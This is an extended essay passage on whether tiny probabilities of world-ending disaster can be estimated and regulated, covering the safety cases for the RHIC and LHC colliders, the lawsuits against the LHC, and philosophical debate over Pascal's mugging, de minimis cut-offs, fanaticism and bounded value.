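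The revised Brookhaven report gives him some support. If iron is nearly as good as gold for making strangelets, and lower energies are better than higher ones, the evidence from stars limits the probability of disaster to about 10⁻²¹ over RHIC's lifetime, or 10⁻²² a year. That is far below the radiation threshold and about level with the threshold that includes future lives. Physicists can therefore reach such numbers if they may rely on well-supported theory, so whether the limits are workable depends mostly on how much theory a safety case may assume.

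Some critics questioned the emphasis on survival, since people take risks for pleasure and might prefer a richer collective life to a slightly safer one. Kent replied that preserving life is the value people share most widely, and that a policy based on any other value would need an agreement that does not exist. He could also have pointed out that mountaineers choose their risk, whereas most of the six billion people exposed to any risk from RHIC had never heard of it.

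Several people involved in policy at CERN and Brookhaven liked the comparison with asteroids. Astronomers estimated the yearly chance that an asteroid 10 kilometres across hits the Earth at about 10⁻⁸. Such an impact might well cause human extinction, so the yearly risk of extinction by asteroid is perhaps 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸. The "asteroid test" accepts an artificial risk below about 10⁻⁹ a year. A stricter version requires the artificial risk to be very small compared with the asteroid risk. Divided over ten years, the main supernova bound is 2 × 10⁻⁹, which narrowly fails even the lenient version. The best lunar bound, at 2 × 10⁻¹², passes it easily.

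Kent reported that many thoughtful people found this test reasonable, but he agreed with those who did not. Everyone now alive will almost certainly die within 120 years, but an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year could not justify those deaths by pointing out that far more people die naturally. The lenient version of the test allows six expected deaths a year among six billion people, and the existing risk from asteroids does not justify them.

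The test also assumes that the risk of asteroid strikes is unavoidable or small enough to tolerate, but scientists were already studying how to prevent them. If governments learned to deflect every large asteroid, that risk would fall almost to zero and the test would rule out nearly any collider, even though colliders would be no more dangerous than before.

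## The Large Hadron Collider: whether a tiny probability can be known, and what courts did

A limit such as Kent's 10⁻¹⁵ a year is useful only if somebody can show that an experiment meets it. The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), a 27-kilometre ring near Geneva, became the main test of whether this is possible. Before CERN switched it on in September 2008, some people feared that it would make a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists produced a stronger safety case than Brookhaven's but gave no probability. Three Oxford researchers replied that any safety case might be wrong, and that this possibility could matter more than the calculated risk. Opponents also went to court, but every case failed before a judge had weighed the chance of disaster against its size.

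### Cosmic rays and slow black holes

CERN designed the LHC to collide protons at seven times the energy of the next most powerful collider, but some cosmic rays collide with even more energy. Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² cosmic rays energetic enough to match the LHC have hit the Earth since it formed. The LHC was expected to produce about 2 × 10¹⁷ collisions in its two main detectors. Cosmic rays have therefore produced the equivalent of the whole LHC programme about 100,000 times on the Earth, a billion times on the Sun and 10³¹ times across all the stars in the visible universe.

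The Earth's survival limits the chance of disaster over the whole programme to roughly 1 in 100,000, and the Sun's survival limits it to 1 in a billion, by the method that the Brookhaven committee used for the Moon. Observations of other stars do not lower this limit to 1 in 10³¹, because astronomers would not notice if one star in 10²² had vanished.

These bounds share the weakness that Dar and colleagues found in the lunar argument. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while one made by the LHC might be slow enough to stay inside it.

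CERN's reasons for dismissing the risk from black holes had also changed, as *The Black Hole Case* (Eric E. Johnson, 2009) describes. (Johnson, a law professor, is not the Eric Johnson who defends objective probability.) In 1999, physicists said that no collider in the foreseeable future could make a black hole. Two years later, theorists showed that the LHC could, if space has extra dimensions of the right kind. A CERN group replied in 2003 that such black holes would evaporate at once through Hawking radiation, but in 2004 William Unruh, a pioneer of the theory, questioned it. CERN then needed a safety argument that would hold even if the black holes did not evaporate.

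Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, supplied most of it. They still expected the black holes to decay in about 10⁻²⁷ seconds, because anything ordinary particles can form should be able to break up into ordinary particles again. But nobody has observed Hawking radiation, so they also asked what would happen if the black holes were stable.

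Most stable black holes would carry an electric charge, because the quarks that formed them do. Charged black holes produced by cosmic rays would slow down and stop inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. A black hole could avoid stopping only by losing its charge, through a process that depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. If that physics is wrong, black holes may not decay, but they would probably keep their charge too. The argument about charge would therefore probably still hold if the argument about decay failed in the most obvious way.

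Giddings and Mangano then assumed that the black holes were both stable and neutral. A fast, neutral black hole would pass through the Sun but stop inside a white dwarf or a neutron star, which are burnt-out stars of extremely dense matter. How fast it would then grow depends on the distance below which extra dimensions would make gravity stronger than usual. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole inside the Earth would not grow significantly before the Sun died. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes would already have destroyed white dwarfs that are known to be at least a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so any black holes that could endanger the Earth would already have destroyed those white dwarfs. For this result, Giddings and Mangano assumed the fastest possible growth in the Earth and the slowest possible growth in the stars.

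Ellis and colleagues also compared the chance of a strangelet forming in RHIC's collisions to that of "producing an icecube in a furnace", because measurements had shown that the collisions produce matter at about 1.6 trillion degrees. RHIC had also collided copper nuclei, which are close in mass to iron, and the results followed the same pattern as those for gold. This supports the assumption about iron that the best lunar bound relies on.

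Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever" from black holes, and Ellis and colleagues concluded that there was "no conceivable danger". CERN's Scientific Policy Committee reviewed and endorsed the report, according to KIT's *LHC Sicherheit*, a German summary. The work has to be repeated for more powerful machines. In *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production at future 100 TeV collider* (2016), Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated it for a proposed collider with about seven times the LHC's energy.

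### The chance that the argument is wrong

Suppose a careful report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. Then

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|¬A) P(¬A),

where P(X|A) is the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the probability if it is flawed. The report gives only P(X|A).

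Suppose, with invented figures, that the argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is 1 in 10,000. Then

P(X) = (10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷.

The probability is about a hundred times the one in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw in the argument. For 8.2 billion people, the expected toll rises from about 8 deaths to about 830. Doubt about an argument can lower a probability as well as raise it, but a stated probability already close to zero can hardly fall further.

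The correction hardly matters for ordinary risks, because a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw makes little difference to a stated risk of 10 per cent. Some small probabilities need little correction too. Lottery organisers deal successfully with odds of less than one in a million, as Ord and colleagues note. One reason is that somebody has to win, so a ticket picked at random would have about the same chance on average even if someone had rigged the draw. Estimates of a collider's safety can't draw on a similar symmetry.

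A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a pessimistic estimate. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all were examined as closely as those in leading journals. Physics papers may be more reliable, but many flawed papers are never retracted. Another study found errors in about 11 per cent of the statistical results in a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, though most of these errors came from rounding or copying.

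An argument can fail in its theory, in the model that applies the theory to a case, or in its calculations. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old because the theory of his time did not include radioactivity. At the Castle Bravo nuclear test in 1954, the designers knew the relevant theory, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8. This error is especially worrying because the designers were capable physicists who knew that lives depended on the answer.

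The more steps an argument has, the more likely it is to contain an error. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in the supernova argument for RHIC. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, the whole argument would have about a 0.3 per cent chance of failing. That is far larger than the risk of 2 × 10⁻⁹ a year that the argument was meant to rule out.

In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a flaw in the argument that it was safe. The Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be alive to observe the Earth's destruction. After correcting for this, they still concluded that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year.

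### How likely disaster is after a mistake

Ord and colleagues applied their formula to the LHC. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths among the 6.5 billion people then alive, the probability that the safety case is flawed, multiplied by the probability of disaster if it is flawed, must be below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. Even if the safety case had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15 per cent. They thought it too bold to assume a figure that low without a substantive argument.

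A defender of the LHC can argue that a mistake in the safety case removes a reason for confidence but doesn't make the machine dangerous. For the Earth to be destroyed, space must have extra dimensions that allow the LHC to make black holes. Those black holes must also be stable, lose their charge, stay inside the Earth and grow quickly, and similar black holes must somehow have left white dwarfs intact. An error in the calculation about white dwarfs would make only the last condition more likely to hold. The chance of disaster given a flaw could therefore be far below both 0.15 per cent and 1 in 10,000.

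This is a good reply to the particular numbers, but the list of conditions comes from the same physics that might be wrong, and it covers only the dangers physicists have thought of. No similar list existed for the extra lithium reaction at Castle Bravo.

Ord and colleagues praise using several arguments, since a later one can still hold if an earlier one fails. If the arguments about decay, charge and dense stars each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the flaws were independent, the chance that all three were flawed would be one in a billion. But a shared mistake could defeat them all, so the last row of the table adds a 1 in 100,000 chance of such a mistake. Each row assumes that the chance of disaster is zero if any argument is sound and 1 in 10,000 if all of them fail.

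| Safety case | Chance that it fails | Chance of disaster | Expected deaths among 8.2 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One argument | 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁷ | 820 |
| Three independent arguments | 1 in a billion | 10⁻¹³ | 0.0008 |
| Three arguments that may share a mistake | about 1 in 100,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 8 |

The extra arguments reduce the risk a great deal, but a mistake they might share limits how far it can fall. A fourth argument would help only if it avoided that mistake, so one by the same people using the same cosmic-ray data would probably add little.

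### A threshold that nobody can certify

Suppose a regulator adopts a threshold of 10⁻¹⁵ for the probability of disaster. If a flawed safety case would mean a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster, physicists must show that the chance of a flaw is less than 1 in 100 billion. To show this from experience with 95 per cent confidence, they would need a record of about 300 billion similar arguments with no flaws.

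A regulator who insists on this kind of proof in effect bans any experiment for which somebody can describe a route to disaster. If the regulator instead accepts "no conceivable danger" as proof, the threshold will probably never stop anything, so the number 10⁻¹⁵ makes no practical difference in either case.

A less extreme threshold could still give physicists a reason to look for independent arguments. For an experiment worth $1 billion, the Hand formula gave a limit of about 1 in 107 million. In the table, the risk with one argument is about 11 times that limit, while the risk with three arguments that may share a mistake is well below it. But the 1 in 10,000 is a guess, and if it were ten times higher, the risk with three arguments would be just over the limit.

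Regulators could also set requirements for the safety case. Ord and colleagues recommend that other people repeat the calculations, and that one team assess the risk while another tries to show that the danger is real. A regulator doesn't need to know the final probability to check whether physicists have done these things.

Some critics objected that the formula would prohibit everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues answered that not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, so the two risks cancel out. This answer works for pencils because no one has a plausible account of how either choice would cause a disaster. It works less well for colliders, because physicists have studied specific ways a collider might cause one, while the account of how a discovery might save lives is much vaguer.

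Their argument also applies to their own paper, as they acknowledge. In their example, correcting a report's probability of 10⁻⁹ raises it to 10⁻⁶. Someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that the correction is a mistake should still arrive at about 10⁻⁷, because the remaining 10 per cent chance of 10⁻⁶ contributes a hundred times the original figure.

### The lawsuits

A Swiss court dismissed a suit against CERN in 2008 because a treaty gives the laboratory immunity from legal process in Switzerland. Opponents elsewhere mostly sued governments that supported the project.

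In the best-known case, Walter Wagner, a retired radiation safety officer, and Luis Sancho, a Spanish science writer, sued several American agencies and CERN in Hawaii, as Scientific American's *Judge scraps lawsuit over Large Hadron Collider* reports. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires an environmental study before "major Federal actions". Judge Helen Gillmor dismissed the case in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* (U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii, 2008) because American funding and participation were too limited for the Act to apply. She described the debate as "of concern to more than just the physicists", but suggested that it belonged in politics.

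Winning the case would not have achieved much. Johnson notes that the Act could only have required a pause while officials wrote the study. A group of physicists, including two Nobel laureates, told the appeal court that the United States paid only 10 per cent of the cost and that withdrawing its money would not stop the project, according to the Atlantic Legal Foundation (2009), which filed their brief.

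The government also argued that Wagner and Sancho lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had no injury of their own. Ashley Tan, a law review editor, summarises the argument as being that the LHC would have to destroy the world to affect Sancho. If courts accepted this reasoning, harms that threaten everybody would be the hardest to challenge.

The appeal judges did find that Wagner lacked standing, but for a different reason. In the Ninth Circuit's *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), they held that an injury requires a "credible threat of harm", not just a speculative fear of future harm, and that Wagner had at most alleged "potential adverse consequences". Symmetry's *LHC lawsuit dismissed by US court* (2010) reports that the judges also found he had sued the wrong party, since the American government does not control the LHC.

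The words "credible threat" set a minimum probability but don't specify whether that minimum falls as the harm grows. The same is true of the "realistic threat" test that law professor Bradford Mank has proposed. Mank (2011) discusses *Summers v. Earth Island Institute*, a Supreme Court decision he had earlier interpreted as rejecting standing based on probabilities alone.

In Germany, a woman went to court to make her government use its CERN membership to stop the LHC from running at full power. She lost in the lower courts in 2008, and the Constitutional Court refused to hear her complaint because she had not substantiated it (Bundesverfassungsgericht, 2010). According to the news report *German fails to prove atom-smasher will end world* (2010), the judges said she could not give "a coherent account of how her fears would come about" and noted that scientists overwhelmingly saw no danger.

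A court can reasonably ask a claimant for a coherent account. This resembles the requirement, in the Australian discussion of recklessness, that a risk be more than a bare logical possibility, and it allows a court to reject a fantasy without estimating its probability. But it doesn't resolve cases in which a claimant has a coherent account of something very unlikely.

A later ruling in the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia came closer to judging the danger itself. Live Science's *Atom Smasher Won't Create Planet-Eating Black Hole, Court Says* quotes an official statement that a hazard was "impossible" according to the state of science, given CERN's reports of 2003 and 2008. This equates the probability of harm if the reports are sound with the overall probability of harm, which is the mistake that Ord and colleagues describe.

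The application to the European Court of Human Rights, *Goritschnig v Austria*, included a request for interim measures, which are orders that apply while a case is pending. Johnson reports that the court refused the request in August 2008 in a brief e-mail that gave no reasons.

### What scholars would have judges do

Johnson thinks that a judge with jurisdiction over CERN could stop an experiment because of its risk alone. American courts use a sliding scale when they decide whether to order a temporary halt before trial: the greater the need for the order, the weaker the case they will accept. Under one version, the claimant must raise "serious questions" and show that the hardships tip "sharply" in his or her favour. The destruction of the Earth would outweigh any delay to physics, so the decision would depend on whether the questions are serious.

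He also found a precedent about a possible landslide. In the 1940s, a railway asked a court to stop a Kentucky coal company from removing the pillars that held up a mountainside above its track. The trial judge refused, partly because a slide would kill someone only if a train was passing. In *Harris Stanley Coal* (1946), the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, accepted that the odds were against a disaster but reversed the decision, declaring that a court of equity "will not gamble with human life, at whatever odds".

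Taken literally, those words set a threshold of zero and would stop the trains as well as the mine. The facts support a narrower rule, that an unlikely death can justify an order. The trial judge had found that the ground would possibly, and even probably, slip, and people can judge the danger of a landslide from experience. The case is therefore little guide to probabilities of one in a billion. In 1892 a New York court had refused to stop a neighbour's blasting, partly because a ban on blasting would end public building works in the city.

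Judges can't easily settle the physics. American courts screen expert evidence partly by asking whether a theory is testable and whether other scientists accept it. Johnson points out that the test here is the experiment the claimant wants to stop, and that many of the scientists who consider it safe depend on particle physics for their careers. He also finds cost-benefit analysis of little use, because small changes to Posner's figures for RHIC turn the net loss Posner calculated into a gain of $1.1 billion.

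Johnson proposes that judges examine how the safety assessment was made, looking for weak theoretical foundations, faulty scientific work, group habits that lead people to overlook danger, and self-interest. His later article, *Uncertain Risk, Science Experiments, and the Courts*, divides self-interest into conflicts of interest and fraud. He wants courts to avoid both never questioning scientists' own assessments, which would leave people without the law's protection when they may need it most, and forbidding all uncertain risk, in which case fundamental research may die out.

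The LHC does badly on some of these tests. Four of the five members of the 2008 safety group worked at CERN, and one of them, Michelangelo Mangano, had written the paper the group relied on for its treatment of black holes, together with Steven Giddings. Johnson adds in *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) that Mangano and Giddings answered only some of the critic Rainer Plaga's objections before the machine started. John Ellis, another member, later called the safety reviews a "foregone conclusion". He may only have meant that the physics was clear, but a judge could reasonably want a review by people who had not already made up their minds.

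Johnson also holds the changes in CERN's reasoning against the laboratory. Those changes are good evidence that physicists were too confident in 1999, but weaker evidence against the 2008 safety case. He describes the argument from Hawking radiation as abandoned, but Ellis and colleagues still used it and added arguments that would hold even if it failed. A laboratory that responds to criticism with better arguments should not be judged more harshly than one that never revises its case.

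Euan MacDonald, who commented on Johnson's work, suggested international regulation of accelerators instead. This would avoid the disputes over standing and immunity, and a regulator could demand an independent review before anyone built an accelerator. The regulator would still have to decide how much doubt to accept.

Johnson's tests mainly help a judge estimate P(¬A), the chance that the safety case is flawed. They help much less with P(X|¬A), the chance of disaster if it is flawed. Suppose a judge finds many conflicts of interest and therefore puts the chance of a flaw at 1 in 10. If the chance of disaster given a flaw is 1 in 10,000, the overall risk is 1 in 100,000, or 82,000 expected deaths, and the judge should almost certainly stop the experiment. If that chance is instead 1 in a billion, the expected toll is less than one death. Johnson takes no position on whether a court should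 have stopped the LHC, and would leave that to a judge who had heard witnesses from both sides.

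## An implausible threat to end the world: whether some probabilities are too small to count

Critics of the LHC could at least describe how the machine might destroy the Earth. In a more extreme case, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging, someone with almost no evidence claims that a vast harm or benefit depends on whether he gets what he wants. The case is named after Blaise Pascal, who held that any chance of eternity in heaven is worth more than any finite reward. If the threshold probability keeps falling as the harm grows, a mugger can apparently make it reckless to refuse him just by naming a larger harm.

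### A stranger who threatens everyone

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in a 2007 blog post. In his version, according to the EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging*, a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people. Bostrom (2009), also titled *Pascal's mugging*, replaced the threat with a promise.

In Bostrom's dialogue, the mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to repay Pascal later if Pascal hands over his wallet. Pascal thinks there may be a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting ten times his money back. The mugger offers 2,000 times as much, but Pascal finds that far less believable and refuses. The mugger then claims to have magical powers that can grant any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that he has these powers, and will keep any promise he makes, at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger promises 1,000 quadrillion happy days. Pascal values his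 wallet at one happy day, so by his own figures his expected gain is about 99 days, and he hands over the wallet.

The mugger wins because Pascal assigns the same probability to promises of every size. If the probability fell at least as fast as the promise grew, a larger promise would never raise the expected gain. That was roughly Pascal's first reply, and it works well for money. It is harder to defend for magic, because a being who could grant a trillion happy days might well be able to grant a quadrillion.

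In *Decision Theory and De Minimis Risk*, Martin Smith imagines a stranger who demands his wallet and threatens to start a nuclear war that would kill billions. Suppose the stranger threatens to kill everyone, the wallet holds $100, and the chance that he means it and can do it is one in a billion. The expected harm from keeping the wallet is then about 8 deaths, or $107 million at $13 million a life. Under the Hand formula, keeping it is negligent if the chance is above about 1 in a quadrillion (10¹⁵), and reckless above about 1 in 100 trillion if the multiple k is 10. Counting Kent's 10¹⁷ future lives lowers the threshold for negligence to about 1 in 10²². Smith thinks it is surely reasonable to keep the wallet however bad the threatened outcome is, and most people would agree.

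### The case for ignoring tiny probabilities

One way to keep the wallet is to ignore any outcome whose probability is below some limit. The French naturalist Buffon proposed this in 1777, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith (2014) and Bradley Monton (2019) have defended versions of it. Lundgren and Stefánsson report in *Against the De Minimis Principle* (2020) that some writers would ignore anything below 1 in 10,000.

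People often ignore small risks. Martin Smith gives the example of driving to the shops for a missing ingredient without seriously considering that he might kill somebody on the way. He also shows what can go wrong if no risk is small enough to ignore. Many people would never kill an innocent person to prevent mild headaches, however many there were. Expected utility theory ranks acts by the probability-weighted average value of their outcomes. If every headache is equally bad, the usual way to represent this refusal in the theory is to treat the death as infinitely bad. But an infinite harm multiplied by a tiny probability is still infinite. The theory then forbids a short drive to buy painkillers for a friend, because the driver might kill a pedestrian.

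Nicholas Smith argues that because nobody can calculate probabilities exactly, a rule for making decisions must tolerate small errors. Everyone agrees that we may ignore outcomes with a probability of zero, so he concludes that we may also ignore those within some small margin ε of zero. Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, objects that the new rule would need a margin of error too. If we may ignore anything below ε, we may also ignore anything below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually everything. Wilkinson adds that Nicholas Smith seems to prefer a version in which the limit varies from case to case and can be lower than every probability involved.

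Monton points out that we only live once, and nobody lives long enough to expect a one-in-a-quadrillion bet to succeed. This is a problem for a common argument for maximising expected value, which is that average results will almost certainly come close to the expected value over enough independent decisions. Wilkinson replies that this may be a good reason for caution about one's own life, but that countless people make moral decisions, so some of the group's long shots can succeed. His reply doesn't work well for extinction, because after one loss nobody is left to make the other bets, though that is hardly a reason to ignore the risk.

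Many people reject long shots simply because they seem absurd. Wilkinson cites evidence that our intuitions about small probabilities are poor. In one study, jurors were just as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1 in 100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1 in a million chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1 per cent chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust the feeling that a small risk can be ignored, but they don't show that we should pay the stranger.

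### Problems with a cut-off

Any exact limit below which risks can be ignored seems arbitrary. Lundgren and Stefánsson quote the philosopher Martin Peterson, who asks why we should ignore a lifetime risk of 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ but not one of 1.00001 × 10⁻⁶. Peterson's solution is a vague limit with clear cases on either side. He says nobody seems to doubt that a lifetime risk of 10⁻¹² is negligible. Lundgren and Stefánsson ask whether that would still be true in a world of 10²⁰ people, where that risk to each person would mean 100 million expected deaths.

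A defender of the de minimis principle could lower the cut-off as the number of people at risk rises. Lundgren and Stefánsson agree that the cut-off has to depend on context, but argue that this leads to a dilemma. If each community judges a risk separately, they may all ignore it even when it will almost certainly kill someone in one of them. If a regulator judges the total risk to everyone over time, including the risks from later decisions, the task is too large for any real person, and the cut-off no longer saves effort. Aven and Seif have replied that the principle is still "meaningful and useful" for handling risk in practice, according to *Can a knowledge threshold save the de minimis principle?* (Stefánsson and Lundgren, 2022).

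The result can also depend on how somebody describes the outcomes. In an example from Martin Smith, he wants to drill into a wall to hang a painting, and the wall has a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing asbestos. Any asbestos is equally likely to be blue or brown, and both are equally harmful. With a cut-off of 1 in 15,000, he must consider the risk of releasing asbestos. If he lists the two colours separately, each has a probability of 1 in 20,000 and he may ignore both. Describing every outcome in full detail doesn't help, because once he specifies the exact quantity of each kind of dust, every possible outcome falls below the cut-off, leaving him none to evaluate. A laboratory could dismiss the risk of extinction in the same way, by treating each route to disaster as a separate risk.

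Cut-offs also violate dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it is at least as good in every possible situation and better in at least one. Lundgren and Stefánsson imagine an analyst who must rank paints for a playground by their health risks. Two of the paints are identical, except that one raises the risk of cancer by less than the cut-off. If the analyst ignores that risk, the two paints rank equally, though one is clearly safer. In a later paper, *Can the Normic de minimis Expected Utility Theory save the de minimis Principle?*, they conclude that no valid decision procedure can include a principle of ignoring risks below a cut-off.

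An obvious fix is to use tiny probabilities only to break ties. The analyst would then choose the safer paint only if everything else was exactly equal. If the dangerous paint cost a penny less, the analyst would choose it. That may be tolerable for one playground and a minute risk of cancer. It is much less tolerable if an experimenter saves a penny by leaving in place a chance of extinction just below the cut-off.

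### Fifty thousand good trades

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show that this conflict is not specific to expected value. In their example, you are on your deathbed with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 0.999. He then offers 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade offers ten times as many years and lowers the probability by only 0.1 per cent, so each looks like a very good deal.

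| Trades accepted | Years of happy life | Probability of getting them |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.999 |
| 2 | 100 | about 0.998 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.37 |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 0.00005 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | below 10⁻²¹ |

Somebody who accepts all 50,000 trades will almost certainly die that night. Every theory of how to value uncertain prospects must have at least one of three properties, each with an unpleasant consequence. On a *reckless* theory, the last ticket is better than the first. On a *timid* theory, some trade along the way is not worth making, because beyond some point no increase in the reward, however large, makes up for a slight fall in its probability. On a *non-transitive* theory, each trade is worth making, but the last ticket is not better than the first.

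"Reckless" is a technical term here, with a very different meaning from the one in criminal law, where it describes someone who takes the risk. Beckstead and Thomas also describe a version for harms, in which a "negatively reckless" person accepts many years of suffering for certain to avoid a minute chance of a sufficiently longer period. This person would hand over the wallet, and in ordinary language we would call them absurdly cautious.

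Wilkinson calls almost the same view fanaticism. It holds that for any probability above zero and any certain good, there is some finite prize so large that a chance of it at that probability is better than the certain good. The prize can depend on the probability, so fanaticism does not imply that one particular prize or harm is large enough for every probability. If extinction would be a finite loss L, a fanatic still compares the benefit B with the expected loss pL, and may take the risk when p is low enough. Beckstead and Thomas likewise distinguish recklessness from what they call infinity obsession, the view that any chance of an infinite reward is better than any finite reward.

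A fanatic who counts only people now alive has a threshold above zero. The devil could start a similar series with one certain death and multiply the deaths by ten at each step. After ten steps he would need 10 billion victims, more than the world's population, while the probability would still be about 99 per cent. The threshold can approach zero only if the possible loss keeps growing, for instance by including ever more future generations.

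### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson accepts fanaticism because he thinks the alternatives are worse. He compares a sure way to save one life with a research project that has a tiny chance of eventually creating infinitely many happy lives. Most people would save the life. He concludes that the research is better, and tries to show this without assuming that expected value is the right measure.

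One of his arguments is about scale. If saving one life for certain is better than a 90 per cent chance of saving two, then saving 1,000 for certain should be better than a 90 per cent chance of saving 2,000. Somebody who rejects fanaticism must either break this pattern sometimes or accept that, for some pair of almost identical probabilities, no reward at the lower one, however large, is better than even the smallest reward at the higher one.

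Wilkinson also argues that rejecting fanaticism makes decisions depend on how much happiness and misery there was in ancient Egypt. That amount is unknown, and it counts towards an outcome's value if the value includes everything that ever happens. Wilkinson shows that when this uncertainty is spread widely enough, a long shot with a large enough prize is at least as likely as the sure thing to reach any given total value, and more likely to reach some totals. The long shot is then better according to stochastic dominance, a very weak principle. When a one in a billion chance is compared with one certain life, uncertainty spread over about a billion lives can be enough.

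Someone who rejects fanaticism would deny that the long shot is better if they knew exactly what had happened in the past. Wilkinson imagines a person who could remove their uncertainty about the past by spending years studying the ancient Indus Valley. Before doing the research, this person must judge the long shot better. It looks irrational to hold that judgment while knowing that they will change their mind whatever the research finds.

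However, reckless theories have similar problems. The St Petersburg gamble pays 2 units of value with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8, and so on. As in the earlier example of a loss with no limit, its expected value is infinite, so the gamble is worth more than any prize it can pay. A person who won any of these prizes would want to exchange it for another ticket, and would want to do the same after each later win. Beckstead and Thomas show that every reckless theory leads to gambles like this and must violate at least one plausible dominance principle. With weak further assumptions, a reckless theory also ranks any chance of an infinite prize, however small, above any sure finite prize. This is because if a tiny chance of a large enough finite prize beats a sure thing, the same chance of an infinite prize must beat it too.

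Wilkinson has shown that rejecting fanaticism has unwelcome implications, but accepting it does too. Neither side's arguments settle what to do about extinction, because that also depends on how large the loss is.

### A ceiling on the value of the future

If the value of the future is bounded, adding more people or more years eventually makes almost no difference. The threshold then stops falling. Let one unit be the loss of everyone now alive, and let N be the number of such populations that a disaster would cost, including future ones. One simple function with a ceiling of 1,000 units is

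L(N) = 1,000N / (N + 1,000).

For small N, the loss is almost N, but it never reaches 1,000, however large N is. The table shows the Hand formula's threshold for an experiment worth $1 billion, with one unit valued at $107 quadrillion. The last row roughly matches Kent's estimate of future lives.

| Populations lost, N | Threshold with no ceiling | Threshold with a ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 107 million | 1 in 107 million |
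| 1,000 | 1 in 107 billion | 1 in 53 billion |
| 1 million | 1 in 107 trillion | about 1 in 107 billion |
| 10 million | about 1 in 10¹⁵ | about 1 in 107 billion |

With this ceiling, a threat can't make it negligent to keep the $100 wallet if the chance that the threat is true is below about 1 in 10¹⁸. The choice of 1,000 is arbitrary, and a higher ceiling would lower this threshold, but any finite ceiling keeps the threshold above zero.

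A ceiling on harm leads to strange choices between the largest disasters. On the function above, the certain loss of 1,000 populations counts as 500 units of harm, while a 50 per cent chance of losing a million counts as about 499.5. A person who used the function would therefore choose the 50 per cent chance, although its expected toll is 500 times higher. Beckstead and Thomas find a ceiling on harm especially hard to believe, because further years of suffering don't seem to become less bad as they add up.

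A ceiling on the value of good outcomes also causes problems. In one of their examples, two options depend on a coin toss. The first gives 10¹⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour of misery on tails. The second gives 10⁸⁰ years of happy life on heads and an hour and one second of misery on tails. If the value of 10¹⁰ happy years is already close enough to the ceiling, the extra second of misery matters more than all the extra years, so the first option is better.

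Bounded value also makes present decisions depend on distant events. If wonderful civilisations had flourished in remote galaxies, the universe might already be near the ceiling on value, and helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would have only trivial value. Bounded value can also still favour long shots. Beckstead and Thomas describe a utopia whose historians can't quite rule out that the records of its glorious past were forged. It might then be better to help a few people only if the past was terrible than to help everyone alive only if it was as good as it seems, because a good past would already have brought the world near the ceiling, where further benefits hardly count.

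A person can avoid some of this by capping the value of humanity's future instead of the value of the whole universe, but must then explain why value on Earth has a limit when value elsewhere does not. According to a summary of Petra Kosonen's *Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future*, ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but Kosonen argues that it does not defeat the case for giving the far future great weight.

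### Every act has some chance of causing extinction

If any chance of extinction above zero made an act reckless, running the LHC would be reckless, but so would cancelling it, because a discovery made there might have prevented a catastrophe. Even staying in bed would be reckless. In the dialogue *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub asks for a pint of beer and appeals to the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the future of humanity. Under this rule everyone would be reckless all the time, so calling an act reckless would not help anyone decide what to do.

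The rule makes sense only if it concerns the net change in risk,

Δ = P(extinction if one acts) − P(extinction if one doesn't).

Under the Hand formula, an act is negligent if ΔL exceeds its benefit B, where Δ is the act's net effect on the probability of extinction and L is the loss extinction would cause. If Δ is zero or negative, the act adds no risk of extinction overall, even though it might cause extinction.

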